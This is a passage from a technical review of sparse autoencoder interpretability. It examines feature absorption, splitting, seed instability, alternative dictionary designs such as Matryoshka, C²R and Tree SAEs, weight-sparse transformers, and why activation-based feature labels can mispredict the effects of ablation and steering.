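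These figures fit the prediction but are weak evidence that absorption is the cause. MLP neurons do not come from a dictionary trained with a sparsity penalty, and their circuits changed even more, so small units may be enough to produce the effect. Different prompts also contain different words and numbers, so their circuits should contain different latents even without absorption. Li and Subramani mention splitting and absorption only as possible confounds. Isolating absorption would require keeping the task fixed and comparing words on which the main latent fires with words on which another latent fires instead.

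### Removing too much or too little

The "short" latent writes $u + v$, where $u$ is the S direction and $v$ represents the word itself, so ablating the latent removes both. A researcher testing whether the meaning of "short" affects some answer would therefore also remove spelling information. In the example, the ablation lowers the spelling score by 4, and someone who trusted the latent's label would wrongly conclude that the model uses the word's meaning to spell it. Steering has the same problem, because adding the latent's decoder direction on "dog" would push the model towards "S" as well as towards the word "short".

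When a feature is split across several latents, editing only one may remove too little. One Gemma Scope SAE, for example, has separate latents for words with a capital "L" and words with a lower-case "l". Suppose three of ten L-words have a capital, and the L direction again has an effect of 4. Ablating the capital-L latent then has an average effect of −1.2, and the model still spells the other seven words as well as before. To a researcher who believed this was the only "starts with L" latent, the result would look like evidence that the model relies mainly on something else.

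When the goal is to remove a concept, as SHIFT does with gender, leaving pieces of it behind is a bigger problem than a wrong estimate. Even if most of the concept disappears on a test set, that set may contain too few examples of the remaining piece to reveal it.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

If splitting depends on dictionary size, so do the units of a circuit. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some dictionary size would give canonical units, which they define as a set that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

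To test completeness, they used SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the latent is novel because it contributes information the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the combined SAE now represents the same information twice. The researchers can then replace the counterparts in the smaller SAE with the new latent and similar latents from the larger one. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by the highest cosine similarity between their decoder direction and any in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2 small, they classed a latent as novel if this similarity was below 0.7.

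By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were missing from another with 768. One of them fires on "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent fires, the smaller SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises from 2.23 to 2.52. A circuit built with the smaller SAE has no latent for "make sure", so any effect of that concept must appear in the error term or be spread across less suitable latents.

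Some of the remaining latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as if the larger dictionary had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with a single latent. In the larger dictionary, ablating the "blue square" latent removes a colour and a shape together, and a circuit for recognising squares needs three latents instead of one.

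The researchers looked for such combinations by training meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents for the 49,152 latents of a GPT-2 dictionary, and represented each latent with about four of them. It broke down an "Einstein" latent into meta-latents that included ones for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, and words that start with a capital "E". The breakdown of a "rugby" latent included one for words that start with "R". This looks much like first-letter absorption, although the meta-SAE was not designed to detect it.

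The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the breakdowns leave out the other 45%. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent from five candidates, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. These results show that many latents have recognisable parts, but not that the model uses those parts separately. Showing that would require editing one part of "Einstein" while leaving the rest in place. A meta-SAE also has its own sparsity constraint, so there is no particular reason to think its latents are atomic either.

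### Changing the random seed

Two training runs can give different latents even when the SAE size is fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. For an MLP in Pythia-160M, 42% of about 32,000 latents were shared, compared with 30% of 131,000 for an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

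Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A circuit that included this latent would need different nodes in another SAE, even though the language model is the same.

Absorption is probably not the main reason that SAEs trained with different seeds share so few latents. When Paulo and Belrose allowed more active latents, the overlap between seeds fell, although absorption becomes rarer. Longer training raised the overlap, although they expected it to increase absorption. They suggest that the low overlap comes from the many local optima of the training loss. The overlap also depends on the training method. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, and *Aligned Training*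 (2026) reports a modified procedure that makes dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B more similar across seeds.

A larger experiment suggests that latents that fail to recur have less influence. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent of one SAE had a close match in the others. Most latents recurred in either nearly every run (stable) or almost none (unstable), and the average recurrence rate was about 75%. They then removed random latents of each kind from the reconstruction, taking four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the stable latents did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

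This is somewhat reassuring for circuits, since a search for large average effects should mostly pick stable latents. But the test averages over ordinary text, so it can miss large effects on individual words, as the circuit search did in the ten-word example. Unstable latents tended to respond to capital letters, punctuation and fragments of words, and a latent of this kind can have a negligible average effect yet account for the whole effect on one word.

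In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) retrained a dictionary of about 65,000 latents seven times, each time keeping the latents that mattered most for Gemma-2-2B's predictions. Only 197 latents were selected in both of the last two rounds. These had an advantage over latents in a fresh run because each round started with the encoder vectors selected in the previous one.

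### When are two latents the same?

These counts all depend on how a match is defined. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures: whether two latents have the same decoder direction, whether they are active on the same inputs, and whether ablating them changes the output in the same way. The paper proves that the first two are independent. Two latents can have the same direction but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together.

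The measures are linked when the rest of the model is linear, so that a fixed matrix $J$ turns a change in the activation into a change in the output. The causal similarity of latents $j$ and $k$ is then

$$s_{\text{causal}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}} \times \cos(Jd_j,\, Jd_k)$$

The left-hand factor measures how much the latents are active together, and the other compares the effects of their directions.

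Suppose a "starts with L" latent in one dictionary is split in another into separate latents for lower-case and capital letters, and all three have the same decoder direction. Suppose also that lower-case words account for 70% of the original latent's squared activation. Measured by decoder direction, both narrow latents have a similarity of 1 to the original. Measured by causal effect, the similarity is $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.84$ for the lower-case latent and $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$ for the capital one. Someone who matched latents by direction alone could treat the capital latent as a replacement for the original and get a very different ablation result.

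Suvorikova and colleagues therefore let a latent partly match several others. They give each latent a mass proportional to its average squared activation, then use optimal transport to move the mass of one dictionary onto the other. In an idealised case of absorption, the specific latent receives the same share of the general latent's mass as it has absorbed. If all ten S-words have equal activations, 90% of the old "starts with S" latent's mass goes to the new "starts with S" latent and 10% to "short".

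A match between two real latents can be much closer in one direction than the other. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, two SAEs with different seeds each had a latent whose top words were "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of one latent's mass went to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the other's mass. A simple matching method would pair them and report agreement, although the second latent is also active in many cases the first doesn't cover. The experiment compared activations, and Suvorikova and colleagues caution that such matches do not establish that the latents have equal effects on the output.

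### Grouping latents

A natural response is to treat related latents as a group. Ablating the "starts with S" and "short" latents together has an effect of −4 on every word, and a circuit that contains both has a faithfulness of 1. Supernodes in attribution graphs already group latents this way. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents together span much the same subspace of activation space across seeds, even though their individual directions differ.

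Steering experiments offer some support. Researchers often choose latents for steering by scoring how differently each one behaves on examples with and without the desired quality, then keeping the top $k$. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, argue that splitting makes this a poor rule, because one fragment of a concept can score highly while an equally useful fragment scores low. Their method keeps fewer than $k$ of the highest-scoring latents and fills the remaining places with the latents from a larger pool whose directions are most similar to theirs. It weights each added latent based on its similarity.

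They tried this with four scoring rules and three tasks on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. The average success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%, for making Llama's text less toxic, and the smallest was 0.02 points. Some of the gain may be unrelated to splitting. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues replaced the lower-scoring half of the chosen latents with random ones from further down the ranking, and some of the resulting sets also beat the top $k$.

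Grouping latents by hand is slow. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) automates it. The method represents each latent by the model's activations on the tokens where the latent fires most strongly, then groups latents whose collections of activations are similar. On the "Dallas" prompt, its groups were similar to those people had made. This is evidence that the method captures similarity of meaning, but latents with similar meanings can have different effects.

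Grouping by similarity should work better for splitting than for absorption. Two latents for different kinds of L-word have much in common. But latent 1085 is only weakly aligned with the S direction and fires on a single word, so either kind of similarity would probably group it with latents for related words rather than with latent 6510. Chanin and colleagues found the connection using a probe, which requires knowing in advance that first letters matter. If the group includes latent 1085, ablating the whole group also removes everything else this latent writes.

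### Does the choice of units matter?

Leask and colleagues conclude from their results that researchers should try dictionaries of several sizes and use the one that suits the task. Latents for individual chemical elements are useful for a question about oxygen, while a general chemistry latent may be better for detecting chemistry. Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. This advice works well for splitting, provided that researchers do not treat the number of latents in a circuit as a property of the model. It is less convincing for absorption, because a latent that means "starts with S, except in 'short'" does not suit any question about spelling.

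A stronger defence is that an inelegant set of units can still describe the activations correctly. With or without absorption, the latents active on "short" add up to $u + v$, so later layers receive the same input. An attribution graph in which the "short" latent promotes the answer "S" also gives the correct size of that contribution.

What the graph loses is the ability to tell two mechanisms apart. One model might read the general S direction $u$ on every word. Another might have memorised the first letter of "short" and read it from the word's own direction $v$. Suppose that either route adds 4 to the score for "S":

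| What later layers read on "short" | Contributions without absorption | Contributions with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| The S direction, $u$ | "starts with S": 4; "short": 0 | "short": 4 |
| The word's own direction, $v$ | "starts with S": 0; "short": 4 | "short": 4 |

With absorption, both models produce the same graph. In Gemma-2-2B, latent 1085 affects spelling because of its S component, so it would have been wrong to interpret the graph in the most natural way, as showing that the model memorised the letter.

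## Can a differently trained dictionary remove the problem?

Because the training loss rewards absorption, several groups have changed the loss or the structure of the dictionary, and most report less absorption. Fewer have checked whether edits to the new latents work better. OpenAI researchers tested circuits, but they had changed the language model instead of the dictionary.

### Nested dictionaries

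*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposed the design that later repairs use as their main comparison. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, keeps its latents in a fixed order and reconstructs each activation several times, first from a short prefix of the list and then from longer ones. With prefix lengths $m_1 < \dots < m_n$, where $m_n$ is the whole dictionary, the reconstruction loss is

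$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big\lVert h - b - \sum_{i \le m_k} z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

A short prefix has room only for latents that help on many inputs, so general latents tend to end up there. They then have to work without the specific latents, which come later in the list.

In the earlier example, the word "short" has activation $u + v$, where $u$ is the S direction and $v$ is the word's own direction. Suppose the first prefix contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent.

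| Code for "short" | Squared error, prefix | Squared error, whole dictionary | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Absorbed | 2 | 0 | about 1.41 |

Under absorption, the prefix has no active latent on "short", so its error is larger by 1. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by only $0.59\lambda$, so it no longer lowers the total loss unless $\lambda$ is above 1.7.

This protection depends on a prefix ending between the general latent and the specific one. If no prefix does, every reconstruction uses both latents or neither, and the original incentive returns. One version of the method fixes the prefix lengths before training, while another draws new lengths for each batch.

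### Feature hedging

Short prefixes also make a different fault, feature hedging, more likely. When a dictionary has too few latents to assign one to each of two correlated concepts, the best available latent points partly towards both.

Suppose that ten S-words, including "short", are equally common and that the prefix has only one latent. The prefix's error is then lowest when the latent's direction is about $0.99u + 0.11v$ rather than $u$, because a slight tilt towards $v$ removes more error on "short" than it adds on the other nine words. If "short" made up half of all S-words, the best direction would be about $0.85u + 0.53v$. The longer prefixes, where "short" has its own latent, favour $u$, so training produces a compromise between the two.

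Absorption puts the general concept into the specific latent, while hedging puts some of the specific concept into the general latent. In both cases, ablating the latent removes something its label doesn't cover. With hedging, this happens on every word where the general latent fires. The usual absorption scores don't measure hedging, so a dictionary could improve on those scores while its general latents took in more of the specific concepts.

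### A penalty across many tokens

An ordinary sparsity penalty adds up the activity on one token at a time, so it takes no account of whether the same latent represents a concept from one token to the next. C²R, which Jin and colleagues proposed alongside their analysis of absorption, adds a penalty that covers a whole batch of tokens. Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations across the batch, $j$ the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and $\rho_{ij}$ the cosine similarity of the two directions (or zero if it is negative). The penalty is the average over all latents of

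$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_j \rVert\big)$$

In a batch that contains each of the ten S-words once, the sum in brackets over just the latents for "starts with S" and "short" is $\sqrt{10} + 1 \approx 4.16$ for the plain code and $3 + \sqrt2 \approx 4.41$ for the absorbed code. The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ widens this gap, because it is 0 for the plain code, whose directions are perpendicular, and 0.5 for the absorbed code. The L1 penalty is instead lower for the absorbed code, at 10.41 compared with 11 for the plain code.

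The sum in brackets doesn't always discourage absorption. In this example it is lowest when the "short" latent has taken over a quarter of the S direction. Jin and colleagues show that the sum rises with the absorbed fraction $\alpha$ only when

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B} + 1}$$

where $A$ is the total squared size of the general concept on tokens without the specific one, and $B$ is the total squared size of the specific concept's own part. In their trained SAEs, 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs met this condition. The median of $A/B$ was about 82, which puts the threshold at about 0.10.

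A more practical concern is that the penalty compares each latent only with its nearest neighbour. Latent 1085, the "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B, has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S direction. If it is no closer to latent 6510, the factor for that pair would be about 0.014, and latent 1085's nearest neighbour is more likely to be a latent for a related word.

Jin and colleagues tested the method by training SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All four designs in the table build on Batch TopK, which keeps the strongest activations in a batch, so the number of active latents can vary by token. OrtSAE penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how active the latents are.

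| Dictionary | Absorption (lower is better) | KL score | Concept removal | Targeted ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 | 0.035 | 0.0045 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 | 0.117 | 0.0370 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 | 0.086 | 0.0061 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.9628 | 0.105 | 0.0226 |

The KL score measures how little the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the activation. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means as much damage as setting the activation to zero. The absorption and KL figures are averages over five training runs.

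Matryoshka training cut absorption by about four fifths, and C²R cut it by about two thirds. Jin and colleagues still favour C²R because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less well. But the difference is small. The Matryoshka SAE caused 4.0% of the possible damage to predictions, compared with 3.8% for Batch TopK, and at layer 20 it had the same KL score as C²R. Matryoshka also had less absorption than C²R on Llama-3-8B (0.035 against 0.041). C²R had less on Qwen3-8B, though even Batch TopK scored below 0.01 there.

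The last two columns report the results of edits. The concept-removal score comes from the automated version of SHIFT, and the other score measures whether ablating the latents chosen for one concept harms a probe for that concept more than it harms probes for other concepts. Both scores rank the four dictionaries in the same order as the absorption score. This is some evidence that reducing absorption makes edits more precise, but the comparison covers only four dictionaries, whose designs also differ in other ways.

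The scores are also low. The Matryoshka SAE closed only about 12% of the gap between the biased classifier and one trained on balanced data, and Chanin's audit of *SAEBench* found serious faults in this test. Both tests also measure classifiers that researchers added, not the language model's own answers. A third test, RAVEL, swaps latents between inputs to check whether this can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. C²R scored about the same as Batch TopK on RAVEL, so its large reduction in absorption brought no clear gain there.

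### Giving each latent a parent

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary. They arrange the latents in layers and assign each latent either to a parent in an earlier layer or to none. With $p(i)$ for the parent of latent $i$, the activation that the SAE uses is

$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } i \text{ has no parent or } z_{p(i)}^* > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

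The loss penalizes reconstruction error for the top layer alone, for the top two layers together, and so on, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method periodically moves unused latents to parents that are often active or leave large errors.

According to Dorrell's theory, an optimal L1 dictionary never contains a latent that turns on only when another is active. A Tree SAE imposes such pairs. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", the "starts with S" latent must be active whenever the "short" latent is.

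But each latent has only one parent, and most words belong to several categories. "Short" starts with S and also describes size. If the SAE makes the "short" latent a child of a size latent, the rule doesn't stop it from absorbing the S direction. The parent's activation also only has to be above zero, so partial absorption is still possible when the parent is barely active.

Cao and colleagues show that latents being active together is poor evidence of a hierarchy. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired only when a latent for times and weekdays was weakly active. They therefore also train a probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires, and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to be among the five in the dictionary that align best with the probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more pairs that met this second criterion than other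 designs, although some of the pairs that the tree assigned still failed it.

The main experiments used dictionaries of 24,576 latents for layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and much less than TopK SAEs, while reconstructing activations better than either. The experiments also tested the matching-pursuit SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. It reconstructed activations best but had more absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs, so better reconstruction doesn't imply more reliable latents.

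Cao and colleagues report that their rigid structure leaves more latents permanently inactive than other designs. Their evaluation covers hierarchy, interpretability and reconstruction, but not steering, concept removal or circuits. The tree could be useful for circuits, because researchers could use it to find which specific latents to check when a general one has no effect, but this would still need testing.

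### Training and selecting for effects

All of these dictionaries learn to reconstruct activations, whether or not the model uses what they reconstruct. An end-to-end SAE, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from the model's output instead. The reconstruction $\hat h$ replaces $h$, the rest of the model runs as usual, and training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid h)\,\Vert\,P(\cdot \mid \hat h)\big) + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

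with the decoder directions held at length 1. The KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions move. This removes the incentive to learn a direction that later layers ignore, like the first coordinate in the earlier "sun" example.

It does not remove the incentive for absorption, because both codes for "short" lead to the same predictions and the absorbed one still has the lower sparsity penalty.

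The objective also permits a new kind of error. In the "sun" example, the activation was $(2, 0, 1)$ and the score for "S" was the sum of the last two coordinates. An end-to-end SAE could output $(0, 1, 0)$, which gives the same score through a coordinate that was zero in the original activation. So when an end-to-end SAE preserves the model's predictions, this mainly shows that training succeeded and is weak evidence about the SAE's latents.

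Martin-Linares and Ling use effects to select latents instead of to train them. Their method starts from a Matryoshka SAE and gives each latent in the shortest reconstruction the score

$$A_j = \text{99th percentile of } \big|\,z_j\,(\nabla_h L \cdot d_j)\,\big|$$

where $L$ is the model's next-token loss, $d_j$ has length 1, and the percentile is over sampled tokens. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, freeze those latents' encoder vectors, and retrain everything else from scratch. Seven rounds of this produced the core of 197 latents described earlier.

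Because the score uses a percentile, a latent active on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero, however large its effect when it fires. The method could therefore select a "starts with S" latent but never one for "short". That suits a search for general latents, but the core isn't a complete list of what matters for the model's predictions.

As a check, Martin-Linares and Ling trained a dictionary with a core of random encoder vectors. The random core became almost inactive during training, while the selected core stayed active. This shows that the selected vectors are useful, but almost any trained latents would probably beat random ones. A comparison with low-scoring trained latents would better test whether attribution picks the right ones.

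The final dictionaries matched or beat Matryoshka SAEs on several *SAEBench* tests, most clearly on absorption and RAVEL. The RAVEL result is more relevant to causal analysis because it comes from interventions. In the main comparison, the core latents did not count towards the limit on active latents, but the trends were similar when they did. At the strictest sparsity settings, the latents scored much lower on an automated interpretability test.

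Only the encoder vectors, which largely determine which inputs a latent responds to, carry over between rounds. This also matters for causal claims, because the decoder directions are learned afresh each time. The same core latent can therefore write a different direction after retraining, and a researcher would have to repeat any ablation. Martin-Linares and Ling did not test whether the core makes circuits smaller or more stable.

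### Making the model itself sparse

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The researchers also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each site.

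A circuit in such a model consists of the model's own neurons and channels, with nonzero weights as its edges. If a neuron that detects words starting with S did not activate on "short", the exception would be part of how the model works, not an artefact of a dictionary trained afterwards.

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained an on-off switch for every node to minimise both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that were off took their average value over the training data. At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models that predicted text equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model could not easily do the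 task by another route.

Patching would miss nodes that take the same value on both prompts, such as those that copy a variable's name. Setting nodes to their averages can reveal them. Gao and colleagues found that patching gave better scores in early experiments but less satisfactory circuits.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

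A circuit for closing brackets estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high score on the original task, because the circuit predicted an error that the researchers had not used to find it.

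The researchers interpreted only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They compared sparse models with neurons in dense models, not with SAE latents, so the sixteenfold reduction doesn't show an advantage over circuits of latents. The circuits also don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces each node's value with its value on other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent.

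The main drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the approach to reach the most capable models.

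They also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose sharply. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. But each bridge is a kind of SAE, with the sparse model's activations as its latents, so a successful edit shows only that the translated direction can change the dense model's answer. The dense model may normally compute its answer differently from the sparse one.

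## Does what activates a latent tell us what changing it will do?

Training does not force a latent's encoder vector and decoder direction to match. A label based on the texts that activate a latent describes what its encoder responds to, but the effects of ablation, patching and steering depend on the decoder direction and how later layers use it. For example, a latent might activate on opening brackets while its decoder direction makes a closing bracket more likely. The label "opening brackets" would then be accurate about what activates the latent but would mislead a reader about the effect of steering with it.

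### Detecting an input and promoting an output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov drew this distinction in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (2025). Their input features mainly capture patterns in the text that the model reads, and their output features have an effect on the model's output that a person can understand. To tell the two apart, they start from the tokens that a latent would promote if no later layer intervened. With $W_U$ for the matrix that turns the model's final activation into logits, these are the tokens with the largest entries in

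$$W_U\, d_i$$

A latent has a high input score when these tokens are also the ones that activate it most, and a high output score when amplifying it makes these tokens more likely in the model's actual output. Few latents scored high on both. When Arad and colleagues discarded the latents with low output scores, steering worked two to three times as well.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues applied the same idea to labels in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). Usually, a language model reads the texts that activate a latent and writes a description. They instead gave the describing model either the tokens with the largest entries in $W_U d_i$ or the tokens whose probabilities rose most when they amplified the latent. The first list takes almost no compute but leaves out the effect of later layers, which the second includes. Descriptions based on outputs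 captured the effects of steering better than descriptions based on inputs, and combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results on tests of activation and of effect. The output-based descriptions also helped them find inputs that activated seemingly dead latents.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 dictionaries

If labels describe what activates a latent, a dictionary with very clear labels might still be poor for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity, on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

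Their interpretability score measures only the input side. A language model writes a description of a latent and then uses it to predict which new texts will activate the latent. For steering, they used a test called AxBench, in which a language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept ($C$), follows the instruction ($I$) and reads fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

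$$\frac{3}{\frac1C + \frac1I + \frac1F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any scale gives 0, so a latent can't score well if changing it produces nonsense that contains the concept.

The two scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents per token, and close to zero or negative among those with 520 or more. But each data point is an average over a whole SAE, so we can't tell from this study whether the most interpretable latents within one SAE are the best ones to steer with.

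Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to choose latents by their effects. They amplify a latent and measure how much this changes

$$C_k(p) = -\frac1k \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

the average negative log-probability of the $k$ most likely next tokens. The paper interprets a lower value as greater confidence, but the formula can give the opposite result. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. This doesn't affect the selection, because the method ranks latents by the absolute size of the change.

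| Latents used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| High output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Large change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting latents by output score raised the steering score by 71–80%, less than the two- to threefold gain Arad and colleagues reported, though they used different SAEs. Selecting by confidence did better still. The paper reports an average advantage over the output score of 52.52%, but the mean scores in the table give 41%, 37% and 13%. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, since the researchers tried several groups of highly ranked latents on each SAE and kept the group that steered best. Even the best scores are low on a scale that runs to 2.

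After this selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to −0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and usefulness diverge most for the latents that steer best. But this correlation uses each SAE's percentage improvement over its starting score, while the earlier one used the score itself. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the two correlations are not comparable. Interpretability therefore doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but it may still predict the final steering score.

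### Why natural prompts can't settle the question

Another common way to find latents for a behaviour is to run the model on many prompts and look for latents whose activations rise and fall with the behaviour. In earlier experiments, Arad and colleagues, and Tiwari and colleagues in *Decodability Is Not Causality* (2026), found that such evidence does not always predict what editing a latent will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that it often cannot, whatever statistic the researcher uses.

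A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents how much of the text is in French, and the second how much of it is about France. Suppose also that the two are equal on every prompt in the dataset. A "French text" latent has decoder direction $(1, 0)$, and the model's score for the answer "Paris" is

$$F_t(x) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

for some number $t$. The bracket is zero on every prompt in the dataset, so the score is always $x_2$, whatever the value of $t$. The latent's activation therefore predicts the score perfectly, and a regression of one on the other has a slope of 1. Steering by one unit along the latent's direction changes $x_1$ but not $x_2$, so it changes the score by $t$. If $t$ is 0, steering does nothing. If $t$ is −5, steering towards French text lowers the score for "Paris" by 5. All these models produce exactly the same data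 until somebody intervenes.

The general argument works the same way. The differences between the activations in a dataset span some subspace $V$. Take any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and any activation $x_1$ from the dataset, and replace the output function $F$ with

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

Nothing changes on the dataset, but the effect of an edit changes by the dot product of $\zeta$ with the average edit. If the average edit points even slightly outside $V$, a suitable $\zeta$ can make its effect any number, positive or negative.

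This was normal in Guo and colleagues' experiments. They compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most eleven prompts. The differences among eleven activations span at most ten dimensions, while a single token's activation has 768 to 4,096 dimensions in the models they used. For a typical steering edit, the part outside the observed subspace was over 99.9% as long as the whole edit.

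A more varied dataset would span more dimensions, and if it spanned all of them, this argument would no longer apply. The proof also treats the model as a black box that could be almost any smooth function. Someone who has the model's weights can compute its gradient, which is enough to distinguish the values of $t$.

### Three reasons for the gap

Guo and colleagues therefore take as their target the average gradient estimate of an edit's effect, the quantity that attribution patching computes for single prompts:

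$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\big]$$

Here $\Delta(h)$ is the change that the edit makes to activation $h$. They compare this prediction with that of a linear probe, in this case a regression of the output on the activation's component along the latent's decoder direction. The difference between the two predictions is exactly the sum of three parts, and each row of the table isolates one. The final column comes from evaluating the output before and after the edit.

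| Reason for the gap | Activations | Output | Edit | Probe | Gradient | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output is curved | −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Something else varies with the latent | $x_1 = x_2$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit and sensitivity vary together | 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the probe draws a straight line between the two observed points, but the curve is steeper than the line at those points.

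The second row is the "Paris" example with $t = 0$. The probe attributes to the latent the effect of everything that tends to accompany it. Splitting and absorption make this worse, because they can spread one concept over latents whose activations depend on each other. Guo and colleagues roughly estimate that other directions in the activation could predict about 99% of the variance along a typical selected latent's direction. The same error arises when an ablation changes tokens that aren't part of the probe's input.

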